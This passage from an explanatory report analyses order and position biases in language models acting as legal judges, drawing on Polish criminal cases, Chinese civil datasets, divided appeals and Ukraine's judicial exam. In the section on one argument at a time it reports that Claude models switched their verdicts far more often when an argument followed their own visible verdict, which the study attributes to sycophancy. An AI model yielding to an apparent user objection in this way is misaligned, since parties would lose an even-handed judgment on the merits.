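Only the two changes in bold are statistically significant. The meticulous version removed about a fifth of GPT-4o's order effect but did not meaningfully reduce GPT-5.2's. The justify version roughly doubled the order effect in GPT-5.2. Both models still showed a clear order effect under every version.

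The new instructions also did not remove the effect of intermediate ratings. With every version, GPT-4o still gave higher final ratings after giving an intermediate one. For GPT-5.2, the legal expert and justify versions enlarged this increase by 0.16 and 0.23 points. Under the meticulous version, its pattern looked more like the human one, with an early rating strengthening the effect of whichever part came last.

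These results count against the idea that a well-chosen sentence in the prompt is enough to make a judge model impartial between orders. They are much weaker evidence on whether careful reasoning would help, because the models had no opportunity to do any. A language model works through a problem by writing out intermediate steps, either in its answer or in a separate reasoning stage before it. The models couldn't write out steps in their answers because the question demanded only a number. GPT-4o has no separate reasoning stage. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* explains that GPT-5.2's reasoning stage is off by default and that users can set the temperature only while it is off. Bessis and colleagues set the temperature and left the other settings alone, so GPT-5.2 must have produced its ratings without a reasoning stage.

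Telling a model to take its time has little effect when it must answer immediately. The justify version was similarly weak because it told the models to be ready to give reasons but never asked for any. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, OpenAI recommends asking the model to outline its steps before it answers, which this experiment prevented.

Bessis and colleagues deliberately left out step-by-step reasoning because a model that reasons in writing may well give a provisional opinion partway through, and they were trying to measure the effect of provisional opinions. This was sensible for the experiment, but it leaves open how a judge model would behave when it writes out its reasons, as most people would want it to in a legal dispute. Reasoning could reduce the order effect by making the model go back over the earlier evidence. It could also increase the effect if the model commits to an early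 view, as GPT-4o's results with two ratings suggest it might.

### From a rating to a verdict

A higher guilt rating doesn't necessarily mean a conviction. Polish courts, like many others, convict only if the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas the models were estimating a probability. Suppose a court would convict at a rating of 9 or above. Raising a rating from 8.9 to 9.1 would change the verdict, but raising it from 4.8 to 5.0 would not. The effect of order on verdicts therefore depends on how many cases lie near the threshold, and six cases are far too few to estimate that.

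Experiments on people don't settle whether order effects on guilt ratings extend to verdicts. Among the law students mentioned earlier, order affected guilt ratings but not convictions. When Qiao and Lagnado asked people to judge the evidence item by item, order affected both.

The averages also can't be converted into a flip rate. A rise of 1.23 points could come from a small shift in every case or a large shift in two or three, and these could change very different numbers of verdicts. But Bessis and colleagues have published the individual ratings, so anyone could choose a threshold and count how often each defendant passes it in each order.

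## Plaintiff's and defendant's evidence in Chinese civil cases

The Polish criminal cases show that order can change a guilt rating, but six cases are too few to show how often it changes an outcome. In *Legal Fact Prediction*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested the order of evidence on a much larger set of Chinese civil cases. A court had already decided each case, so the researchers could also see which order led to more accurate predictions.

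### From evidence to a predicted judgment

The order test is a small part of a study about forecasting judgments. Litigants and their lawyers want to know how a case is likely to end so they can plan their strategy. Most programs that predict judgments start from the legal facts, which are the facts the judge has accepted on the evidence. Early in a lawsuit, no judge has ruled on anything yet, so the parties have only their evidence.

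Liu and colleagues therefore split the task into two steps. The model first reads the evidence and infers which facts a court would accept, then predicts the judgment from those facts. Their example is a house lease dispute, and the deposit dispute works in much the same way. Suppose the tenant sues for the £600. The plaintiff's evidence is the previous tenant's letter about the hot pan, and the defendant's is the signed inventory. The model might first infer that the worktop was undamaged when the tenant moved in, and would then predict that the tenant loses.

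An order effect could occur at either step. If reading the letter last led the model to infer that the burn was already there, the judgment could change even if the second step were sound. Comparing the facts the model infers in each order would show whether this happens.

The dataset, LFPBench, contains 657 civil cases of ten types. All are first-instance cases, which means they were not appeals. Each entry lists both sides' evidence and the real outcome. The plaintiff can win completely, win in part or lose. In the deposit dispute, these outcomes would mean getting back all of the £600, some of it or none.

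### Does the last party gain?

Liu and colleagues tested for order effects using the cases in which both sides had submitted evidence. They put all of one side's evidence first, then reversed the two blocks. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller, openly available model. The study first appeared in 2024, and these models are now several generations old.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models favour whichever party comes last. If so, plaintiffs should lose more often, or win completely less often, when the defendant's evidence is last. These are the main changes:

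| Prediction | Plaintiff's evidence last | Defendant's evidence last | Real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff loses (average of all models) | 5.99% | 8.83% | 17.18% |
| Plaintiff loses (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 1.84% | 18.40% | 17.18% |
| Plaintiff wins completely (GPT-4o) | 16.26% | 12.27% | 17.18% |

The average supports the conclusion, but most of its rise comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The plaintiff's loss rate rose by 16.56 points with Claude, almost six times the average rise of 2.84, and hardly changed with GPT-4o. The plaintiff's complete wins fell by 4 points with GPT-4o, however, so both models shifted towards the defendant.

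The smallest models predicted a partial win almost every time, in both orders. That is a reasonable guess, since 65.64% of the real cases ended in one. But a model that gives nearly the same answer to every case has little room to show an order effect, so its stable predictions don't mean that it weighed the two sides' evidence evenly.

The conclusion therefore rests mainly on one model. Even for that model, the test can't separate recency from position bias.

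### What the totals can and cannot reveal

Liu and colleagues report only the total for each outcome in each order, so readers can't compare the two predictions for each case, but the totals do set a minimum for the flip rate. The table's percentages for the individual models and the real outcomes all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 326, so the test probably used 326 cases. If so, Claude predicted 6 losses when the plaintiff's evidence came last and 60 when the defendant's did, which means at least 54 predictions (16.6%) must have changed. The true flip rate could be higher, because some changes may have cancelled out and others may have been between a complete and a partial win.

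Repeat noise can't plausibly explain Claude's result. There were 6 losses in one order and 60 in the other, so at most 66 cases moved into or out of the "loss" category when the order changed. Noise alone would move cases in each direction about equally often. If no case was a loss in both orders, the split was 60 to 6, which is far too uneven for noise. Any overlap would make it more uneven.

GPT-4o's result is less certain. Its complete wins fell from 53 to 40, but those totals don't show how many individual cases changed. If 13 cases stopped being complete wins and none became one, that would be strong evidence of an order effect. But the totals would be the same if 29 cases stopped being complete wins and 16 others became complete wins, and noise would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. GPT-4o was unstable enough on the divided American appeals to make this second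 possibility believable.

These figures exclude cases with evidence from only one side, which make up about half of the dataset if the test used 326 cases. Including them would lower Claude's minimum to 8.2%.

### One order can be more accurate

The two answers in the deposit dispute conflict, but we can't tell which is right. LFPBench includes real outcomes to compare with the predictions, and Claude's accuracy rose from 39.78% to 49.64% when the defendant's evidence came last.

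The loss rates suggest why. The plaintiff lost about 56 of the 326 cases. With the plaintiff's evidence last, Claude predicted only 6 losses, so it must have missed at least 50 of the real ones. With the defendant's evidence last, it predicted 60. A model can get the overall rate right while getting individual cases wrong, but the rise in accuracy suggests that a fair number of the 60 were right.

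Putting the defendant last may have improved Claude's predictions without improving its reasoning. Claude may simply have favoured plaintiffs too much, and the order may have offset this by shifting its predictions towards the defendant. The same shift would make predictions worse for a model that already favoured defendants too much. Choosing an order because two errors happen to offset each other is unreliable, since they may not do so with a new model or a different type of case.

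The real outcomes may not be a neutral standard either. In a Chinese civil trial the plaintiff normally presents evidence first, so the judges whose decisions Claude was predicting had probably heard the two sides in the order in which Claude predicted best. If those judges gave extra weight to what they heard last, as the Polish judges did, a model with the same leaning would match their decisions more often without being fairer. Matching the court's order effect is useful to a litigant who needs a forecast to decide whether to settle, but it is no advantage in a model meant to decide the dispute itself.

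Accuracy is not a good measure of even-handedness either. A program that always predicted a partial win would be right in 65.64% of cases and pass every swap test without reading any evidence.

Claude predicted defeat for about one plaintiff in 54 when the plaintiff's evidence came last, and for nearly one in five when the defendant's came last. If a plaintiff's lawyer had pasted in the defendant's evidence first and the client's own second, Claude would almost never have warned of a loss, although about one plaintiff in six lost.

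### A later test in a simulated courtroom

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, tested newer models on Chinese civil cases by simulating whole trials. One model plays the judge and another plays both parties. Each trial includes opening formalities, the examination of evidence, debate, closing statements and a judgment. The plaintiff presents evidence and explains what each item should prove, and the defendant can object. After the main stages, a model summarises the proceedings so that the judge doesn't have to work from the full transcript. The judge can also look up statutes in a library of more than 17,000 provisions.

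A separate run of a language model then compares the simulated judgment with the real one and scores it on five aspects. In the main set-up Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese model, was the judge, the summariser and the scorer. On a set of 30 cases, changing the order of the evidence lowered the overall score from 5.47 to 5.09:

| Aspect of the judgment | Weight in overall score | Usual order | Changed order |
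|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the real conclusion | 35% | 5.53 | 5.23 |
| Sums of money | 25% | 4.73 | 4.20 |
| Who is liable, and for how much of the loss | 20% | 6.17 | 5.63 |
| Legal basis | 10% | 5.77 | 5.57 |
| Handling of several parties or claims | 10% | 5.43 | 5.27 |

The overall drop of 0.38 is as large as the one when Chen and colleagues removed the statute library. They see this result as consistent with research on order effects in people, but they don't report which side gained or exactly how they rearranged the evidence. A lower score means only that the judgments looked less like the real ones, which could happen whether the judge model favoured plaintiffs, defendants or neither.

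It is also not a pure order effect. In Liu and colleagues' test, the model reads the same lists in both orders, whereas in a simulated trial the parties respond to what they have just heard. A different order of evidence can therefore lead to different objections, debate and summary, so the judge model no longer bases its judgment on the same material. The summary matters a good deal. When Chen and colleagues had a much smaller model write it and changed nothing else, the score fell to 5.00.

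Chen and colleagues give average scores for each condition but don't report how much the average changes when the same 30 cases are rerun in the same order. Without that figure, it's hard to say how much of the 0.38 is due to order and how much to variation between runs.

The scores for separate aspects fell most for liability and the sums of money, which suggests an effect that Liu and colleagues' three outcomes can't capture. Suppose a model awards the tenant £500 of the £600 in one order and £100 in the other. Both are partial wins, so LFPBench would record no change, although the tenant would be £400 worse off. About two thirds of the real cases in the order test ended in a partial win, so even a case-by-case comparison of the three outcomes could miss much of the effect of order in civil disputes, where the argument is often about how much one side owes.

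A current model could do better or worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the LFPBench cases. GPT-5.2 showed a smaller order effect than GPT-4o in the Polish cases, but *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (2026), which tested how models weigh evidence outside the law, found stronger position biases in newer models than in their predecessors. Testing a current model would require running the LFPBench cases in both orders again and publishing the prediction for each case.

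## Opposing arguments swapped in appeals that divided the judges

In an appeal, the parties usually accept the facts and argue about the law. Suttle and Lillis tested whether the order of the parties' arguments changes who wins. They gave language models acting as judges the facts of an appeal that had divided the judges, along with a short argument for each side, then swapped the order of the arguments and asked for a verdict again. Only the extended version of their study includes this test. A shorter conference version covers persuadability, which is how far a model's verdicts depend on who wrote the arguments.

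### Fifteen appeals and four advocates

The study covers 15 appeals in which at least one judge dissented. Five are American and come from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection. The other ten are recent decisions, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales and five from the Irish Supreme Court. OpenAI's o1 condensed all of them in the same way.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 wrote the arguments as advocates. Each wrote for both sides of every case, in no more than 300 words, with instructions to be honest and faithful to the facts. No advocate saw its opponent's argument, so neither argument replies to the other, and they make sense in either order.

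Twenty set-ups acted as judge, in ten pairs where one set-up did more reasoning than the other before answering. Usually both were the same model with a different setting, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a thinking budget of 8,000 or 1,000 tokens. The prompt gave the facts and the legal question, then one side's argument, then the other's. It ended with an instruction to think step by step and name the party that should win. Even the set-ups with little or no separate reasoning could therefore work through the case in writing, unlike the models in the Polish guilt experiment.

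### Persuadability

A good judge listens to argument but doesn't simply side with the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis ran 24,000 trials with judge models and assigned the advocates to the two sides at random, so an advocate could win well over half its cases only because of what it wrote. All 20 set-ups favoured some advocates over others. In *Judge Dread?*, an essay for the Law Society of Ireland, Suttle (2026) reports that the stronger advocate in a pairing typically won between 58% and 71% of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge model.

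A model with low persuadability may be forming its own view of the case, or it may be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one and be picking more or less at random. Suttle and Lillis suspect the second explanation for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, which had the lowest persuadability. The order test can help distinguish the two, because a model with a firm view of a case should hold it whichever argument comes first.

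Before any swaps, the main experiment gave some hints of position bias, but it couldn't settle the question because it used only one order. The party that had won in the real court always came first, so a judge model that often chose the first party might only have been agreeing with the court. A steady preference for the second party was more suggestive of bias. When the advocates worked from the facts alone, Magistral Small, a small open model, had a statistically significant preference for the second party in 8 of the 15 cases and never for the first. Qwen3-8B with reasoning preferred the first party in 9 of the 11 cases where it had a clear preference. Suttle and Lillis considered position bias as an explanation for Qwen3-8B's results but thought it more likely that the model was hard to persuade.

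### The two sides reversed

For the swap test, Suttle and Lillis reran the trials in which GPT-4o had argued against GPT-5.1, with the parties and their arguments reversed but GPT-5.1 still arguing for the same party. They chose this pairing because it was the most lopsided. If a judge model responds to the quality of an argument, its verdict should be least likely to change here, so a position effect in this pairing should also appear in the others.

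They report the flip rate and the first-party share for each set-up, but not how many flips went each way. We can calculate this with the formulas from the deposit example. For 17 of the 20 set-ups, the published percentages fit exactly 116 pairs of readings; the other three seem to be missing a few answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with longer reasoning had a flip rate of 18.1%, or 21 of the 116 pairs. Its first-party share was 43.5%, or 101 of 232 readings, which is 15 fewer than an even split. So 18 of the flips must have gone to the second party and 3 to the first.

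| Judge model | Flip rate | First-party share | First place won both times | Second place won both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, longer reasoning | 11.2% | 51.3% | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 50.9% | 11 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 18.1% | 43.5% | 3 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 21.6% | 40.9% | 2 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24.1% | 56.9% | 22 | 6 |
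| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 25.9% | 40.5% | 4 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 31.0% | 57.8% | 27 | 9 |
| Magistral Small | 37.9% | 40.5% | 11 | 33 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% | 35 | 32 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-nano have the same first-party share, yet the winner changed in 13 pairs for one and 67 for the other.

The models differed in which party they favoured. Of the 20 set-ups, 11 favoured the first party at least slightly and 9 favoured the second. Both Claude models favoured the second party in every set-up, but one Qwen model favoured the first and the other the second. A lawyer would therefore need to know which model was judging to know which position it favoured. Models judging non-legal answers sometimes agree more. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, the models chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons,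 and whichever came second in only 4.2%.

With reasoning, Qwen3-8B sided with whichever party came first in 27 of its 36 flips, so at least part of its preference for the first party in the main experiment was position bias. Magistral Small still leaned towards the second party after the swap.

More reasoning didn't make the verdicts steadier. The set-up that reasoned more had a higher flip rate in seven of the ten pairs, an equal rate in one, and a lower rate in two. Most of the differences were only a few flips. The large exception was GPT-5-nano, whose flip rate fell from 57.8% with minimal reasoning to 31.0% with medium reasoning.

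The order of the arguments still mattered less than the strength of the advocate. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged with reasoning, the strongest advocate beat the weakest about 82% of the time, while the party whose argument came second won 59% of readings.

### Testing the direction of the flips

Claude Sonnet 4.5's 18-to-3 lean towards the second party may be luck. Suttle and Lillis tested the first-party share over all 232 readings, in which Sonnet favoured the first party 101 times and the second 131 times. A fair coin tossed 232 times would land at least that far from an even split about 5.7% of the time. This p-value of 0.057 is just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05, so they don't count Sonnet among the models with a significant position bias.

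That test treats the readings as independent, but they come in pairs. In 95 of Sonnet's pairs, the same party won both times, adding one win each to the first and second positions. Only the 21 pairs in which the winner changed can show the direction of any bias.

If order made no difference, a flip would come from noise alone and would be equally likely to favour either place. The flips would then behave like 21 tosses of a fair coin. There are 2,097,152 possible sequences of 21 tosses. Of these, 1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330 = 1,562 give first place three wins or fewer, and another 1,562 do the same for second place. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 3 is therefore:

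3,124 / 2,097,152 ≈ 0.0015

This is a sign test, a standard method for paired data. The figure of 0.0015 is a new calculation from the published percentages and does not appear in Suttle and Lillis's study. Suttle and Lillis released their data, so anyone can check the split by counting the individual verdicts.

The two p-values differ so much because the first test, which covers all readings, assumes far more random variation than a swap test has. If the 232 readings were independent coin tosses, the number of first-party wins would typically differ from 116 by about 7.6. In a swap test, only flips can move the number away from 116, each by one win up or down, and 21 flips typically move it by about 4.6 (the square root of 21). Sonnet's shortfall of 15 wins is about twice 7.6 but more than three times 4.6. The test over all readings is too cautious whenever fewer than half the pairs flip,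 which was true of every set-up except GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning.

Other studies use the same logic. *The Coin Flip Judge?* applies a sign test to the number of questions on which a model mostly preferred the first answer. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) adds noise to texts that models check for bias. It uses only the verdicts that changed to test whether more went from neutral to biased than from biased to neutral.

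Suttle and Lillis name eight models with a significant position bias in their text but mark only seven in their table. The extra model is Gemini 3 Pro, listed in the text as favouring the first party. The table has Gemini 3.1 Pro instead, with a p-value of 0.743. Google withdrew the older model before the order test, and Suttle and Lillis reran both orders on its successor, so the eighth name may be left over from an earlier draft. Under their test, the published figures support a count of seven.

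Under the sign test, the number rises to 12 of the 20 set-ups, including both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 20 tests, about one would pass the usual cut-off of 0.05 by chance, so a stricter one is sensible. Dividing it by 20 gives 0.0025, and six set-ups still pass: Sonnet with longer reasoning, both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-32B with reasoning, Magistral Small and Mistral Small. All six favour the second party. DeepSeek-reasoner and Qwen3-8B with reasoning favour the first party and narrowly miss the stricter cut-off, with p-values of about 0.004.

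With Sonnet as judge, a party won 43.5% of the time when its argument came first and 56.5% when it came second, a difference of 13 percentage points. Allowing for chance alone, the difference could be roughly 6 to 20 points. The true uncertainty is larger because the 116 pairs come from only 15 cases. If most of the 18 flips came from two or three appeals, the test would still show that order affected those verdicts, but it would be weak evidence of how Sonnet treats divided appeals in general.

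### How many flips noise could explain

The sign test can miss order effects that cancel out across cases. Finding them requires comparing the flip rate with the noise.

As a control, Suttle and Lillis measure how consistently the judge models rule when given no arguments. By the noise formula, two identical runs with longer reasoning should disagree in at most 5.8% of cases for Sonnet and 14.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sonnet's flip rate was 18.1%, about three times its bound. Gemini's was 11.2%, which is below its bound, so noise may account for all of its flips.

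Suttle and Lillis conclude that for almost all the models, reversing the order caused substantially more variation than noise did. That is true when the flips are compared with the noise in a single run, but each swap compares two runs, and noise in either can cause a flip. Five of the 20 set-ups had flip rates within the upper bound for noise across two runs, so noise alone could explain them. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning was slightly above its bound, with 20 flips in 116 pairs when noise could cause about 15, but with so few pairs the difference could be chance.

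Magistral Small's results show why both checks are needed. Its flip rate of 37.9% is below its noise bound of 41.2%, so on that measure there may be no order effect. But its flips split 33 to 11 in favour of the second party, and noise would produce a split that uneven only about once in 800 tests.

The control has its own weakness, because it leaves out the arguments, which can change how noisy a model is. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning is the clearest example. Its consistency without arguments was 72%, which allows disagreement of up to 40%, and its flip rate was 58% (67 of 116 pairs). This high flip rate may not be an order effect. A model that answered at random once it had two arguments to compare would flip in about half of all pairs, or 58 of 116, and 67 isn't far enough from 58 to rule this out. The even split of its flips is also consistent with random answers.

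A better control would give each judge model the same two arguments twice in the same order and count how often its answers differ. Sonnet's result depends much less on such a control. Only 3 of its 21 flips went to the first party, so noise can't have caused many of the other 18.

Running both orders again at the same time would also remove a smaller doubt about whether model updates affected the results. Except for Gemini, the first readings came from the main experiment and the reversed ones from a later follow-up. The argument of the side that won in court was placed first in every earlier reading and second in every later one. If a company had updated its model in between and the new version agreed with the courts more often, the model would appear to favour the argument it read second. Nothing suggests that this happened, and it can't explain why an open model whose files stayed the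 same also favoured the second argument.

### Argument order and name order

After the two arguments, the judge prompt contains a question about which party should prevail and instructions for writing the answer, both of which name the two parties. Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the names whenever they reversed the arguments, so if the landlord's argument came second, the landlord's name also came second in the question.

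Sonnet may therefore have given more weight to the argument it read last, which would be a flaw in how it weighs arguments, or it may have leaned towards the last name in the closing question, regardless of the arguments. Running each prompt in four versions, combining both orders of the arguments with both orders of the names, would distinguish these explanations. If the lean followed the names while the arguments stayed in place, the closing question would be the cause. A simpler first check would be to reverse the names in the prompts without arguments.

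Even if a model's lean changed with the order of the arguments, the cause could be a recency effect or a position bias. Replacing both arguments with blank text would help to tell which.

### One argument at a time

In another experiment, Suttle and Lillis showed the judge models only one side's argument. Each model first decided the case from the facts alone, then received an argument written by GPT-5.1 for the party it had decided against. The argument came either in a new prompt that didn't mention the earlier verdict or as the next message in the same conversation, where the model's verdict was still visible.

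This table shows how often the model changed its verdict:

| Judge model | Fresh prompt | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, longer reasoning | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 29% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 74% | 46% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano was the hardest model to persuade when it had two arguments to compare, but it accepted most arguments when it read only one. This supports the suspicion that it was picking at random between opposing arguments rather than keeping to its own verdict. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict no more often than expected from noise, even when it read only the other side's argument.

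Suttle and Lillis expected a visible earlier verdict to act as an anchor and make models less likely to change it. This happened with GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-reasoner, but the Claude models became far more likely to change their verdicts. Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude result to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. An argument that arrives straight after a verdict can look like an objection from the user, whereas two opposing arguments in one prompt don't present a single user opinion to agree with.

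This matters for any system in which a judge model forms a provisional view before reading both sides' arguments. Suppose the landlord files first, the model gives a preliminary opinion, and the tenant's argument follows in the same conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tenant might gain a good deal from going last, and the swap test would understate that advantage because it puts both arguments in one prompt. This is still a prediction, because the models in this experiment gave their first verdict on the facts alone. But it is another reason, besides the guilt ratings, to make the final decision in a new session.

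### Why divided appeals exaggerate the effect

Suttle and Lillis take their results as evidence that all their models are unstable when legally irrelevant features of the input change. They conclude that the verdicts "are not simply a function of facts and law", and that anyone who uses a model to help decide disputes should know how stable that model is. The evidence of instability is strong for Claude Haiku 4.5 and several of the open models, but weak for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at least for order effects.

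The flip rates would probably be lower in ordinary disputes, because order matters most in close cases and Suttle and Lillis chose only appeals that had divided the judges. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, treat position bias as a fixed push on the odds, in one direction when a party comes first and in the other when it comes second. Suppose that coming second doubles a party's odds of winning and coming first halves them. The same bias then has very different effects, depending on how strong the party's case is:

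| Odds of winning without the bias | Chance when first | Chance when second | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 4:1 | 67% | 89% | 37% |
| 20:1 | 91% | 98% | 11% |

These flip rates include noise, since the model in this example always has some chance of choosing either party. A party with an even case gains 33 points from arguing second, while a party with a very strong case gains 7. So a flip rate measured on divided appeals can't be applied to small claims or benefit decisions, where one side often has a much stronger case.

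The choice of advocates, by contrast, may have lowered the flip rates. GPT-5.1's arguments were usually more persuasive than GPT-4o's, which would have made some of these appeals less close for the judge models. Order might have mattered more between two equally good advocates. Ayyagari proposes saving compute by swapping only the pairs that a judge model rates as nearly tied, where position bias is most likely. Here, the natural cases to rerun with all the advocate pairings would be those with the most divided verdicts in the main experiment.

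There is also no human figure to compare with Sonnet's 18.1%. Suttle notes that nobody knows whether these models are more or less persuadable than human judges, because finding out would require experimenting on judges. Nor does anyone know whether the models are more sensitive to order than human judges would be in these 15 appeals. Each appeal has a dissent, so a competent judge reached the opposite result from the majority after reading the same arguments in the same order.

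## Answer position in Ukraine's examination for judges

Language models have long been sensitive to the order of options in multiple-choice questions, even though options rarely depend on one another and so should be safer to reorder than arguments. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested GPT-4 on professional law questions. It scored 66.1% with the options in their original order, 78.2% with the most helpful order they found for each question, and 53.4% with the most harmful. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) put the right answer in the same position throughout a general knowledge test. One of their 20 models, llama-30B, scored 68.2% when the right answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. Other models favoured other letters.

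Those models are old, and *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest recent models are much less sensitive to position than small ones. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested 19 models on legal questions by showing them the answer options without the questions.

### An exam with the questions hidden

The questions come from Ukraine's examination for aspiring appellate judges. The High Qualification Commission of Judges runs the exam under its regulations, *Положення про порядок складання кваліфікаційного іспиту та методику оцінювання кандидатів* (2024). Every question has one right option (the key) and three wrong ones (the distractors). Candidates normally answer 50 questions on general law and 100 on their own field. A computer draws these questions at random from a bank that the commission publishes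 beforehand. Ovcharov extracted 11,990 questions and their official keys from the bank published in July 2024 and released them as the UA-JudgeExam dataset.

Ovcharov wanted to know how often a model can find the correct answer from the options alone. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one of the wrong options is "perform various everyday transactions". Ukraine's civil code uses the word "minor", so a model that has learned the code's wording could choose the right option without seeing the question. Otherwise, it has little besides the options' position on which to base its choice.

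Ovcharov first removed the questions that were easiest to answer from the options alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given each question's options in eight random orders, without the question itself, and Ovcharov dropped every question it got right five or more times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4% and GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, so removing the questions that one model could guess didn't stop a stronger model from guessing many of the rest.

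### Which positions the models chose

The table shows how often some of the models chose each position on the 8,128 questions, with the options in their printed order. The last two columns compare each model's score with the score it would get from its position bias alone.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Score | Expected from position bias alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 27% | 27% | 22% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
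| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 49.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 32% | 29% | 26% | 34.9% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 20% | 30% | 42% | 32.0% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 59% | 29% | 10% | 27.4% | 24.3% |
| Pixtral Large | 10% | 46% | 25% | 20% | 23.9% | 24.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 2% | 25% | 45% | 29% | 23.9% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 0% | 7% | 1% | 29.2% | 28.7% |

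Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, chose A almost every time, but 16 of the 19 models chose it less than a quarter of the time. Nine of those chose it in about a tenth of cases or fewer. Models from the same company didn't always prefer the same position. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B chose A in only 8% of cases, while Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards D and its Haiku 4.5 towards B.

These preferences are fairly stable. Ovcharov later ran Sonnet twice more on the full set, and its answers differed between those two runs on only 1.6% of the questions. About 7% of its answers differed from those in the original run, which used another company's servers, but its score was almost the same.

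### How a position bias earns marks

Llama scored 29.2%, 4.2 points above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Almost all of that difference came from the exam's uneven distribution of correct answers, so it is little evidence of legal knowledge. Of the 8,128 correct answers, 29.0% were at A, 24.5% at B, 24.1% at C and 22.3% at D.

To find out what a position bias earns by itself, multiply the share of answers the model gives at each position by the share of keys there, and add the results. For Llama:

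0.92 × 0.290 + 0.00 × 0.245 + 0.07 × 0.241 + 0.01 × 0.223 ≈ 0.286

Ovcharov calculates 28.7% from the unrounded shares. Llama's actual score is only half a percentage point higher, so there is hardly any evidence that it recognised any correct answers.

Sonnet's position bias lowered its score because it favoured D, where correct answers were least common. Choosing by position alone would have given it 23.8%, so its score of 32.0% understates how much it gained from the wording of the options. Llama scored only 2.8 points lower than Sonnet, but its score was just half a point above what position alone would have given it, compared with about 8 points for Sonnet.

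If the correct answers were divided equally among the four positions, a model that chose by position alone, such as one that always answered A, would score 25%. In this exam, a model that always chose the same position would score between 22.3% and 29.0%, depending on the position. A strong position bias therefore has only a modest effect on the total score, although it can decide many individual answers.

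### Moving the key through all four positions

The correction for position bias estimates what a model would have scored without reading the options. Ovcharov also tested this directly on 400 of the questions, using GPT-5.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model answered every question four times, with the correct answer at A, then B, then C, then D. The wrong answers stayed in the same order, and the models still could not see the question itself.

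Suppose a model chooses A 10% of the time, B 20%, C 30% and D 40%, regardless of what the options contain. It will be right 10% of the time when the correct answer is at A, 20% when it is at B, 30% at C and 40% at D. These four scores add up to 100%, or 1, as they would for any other fixed set of preferences, because the model always chooses exactly one position. A sum clearly above 1 therefore means that the model's choices follow the correct answer to some extent as it moves. A model that was always right would have a sum of 4.

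| Model | Gap between best and worst position | Sum of the four scores | Average score | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 18.0 points | 1.085 | 27.1% | 23.9% to 30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 points | 1.427 | 35.7% | 32.5% to 38.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 points | 2.009 | 50.2% | 46.1% to 54.2% |

The gap between positions measures position bias, and the sum measures how well the model recognises the key. Nova Pro has a clear gap, but its sum is so close to 1 that the deviation from 1 could be due to chance. Sonnet has by far the largest gap, and it also recognises some keys. GPT-5.6 recognises many more and has the smallest gap.

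Sonnet was right 12.2% of the time with the key at A and 65.0% with the key at D. For at least 211 of the 400 questions, then, it chose the right option at D but rejected the same words at A. Over all four versions of the test, it chose A in 7.7% of its answers and D in 45.0%. From these figures we can work out how often it chose a wrong option in each of those positions:

| Option | Chosen when at A | Chosen when at D |
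|---|---|---|
| Right | 12.2% | 65.0% |
| Wrong | 6.2% | 38.3% |

With the question hidden, an option's position affected Sonnet's choice more than whether the option was right. At both A and D, Sonnet was about twice as likely to choose an option if it was right, but moving an option from A to D made Sonnet five or six times as likely to choose it. Sonnet was much more likely to choose a wrong option at D than a right one at A.

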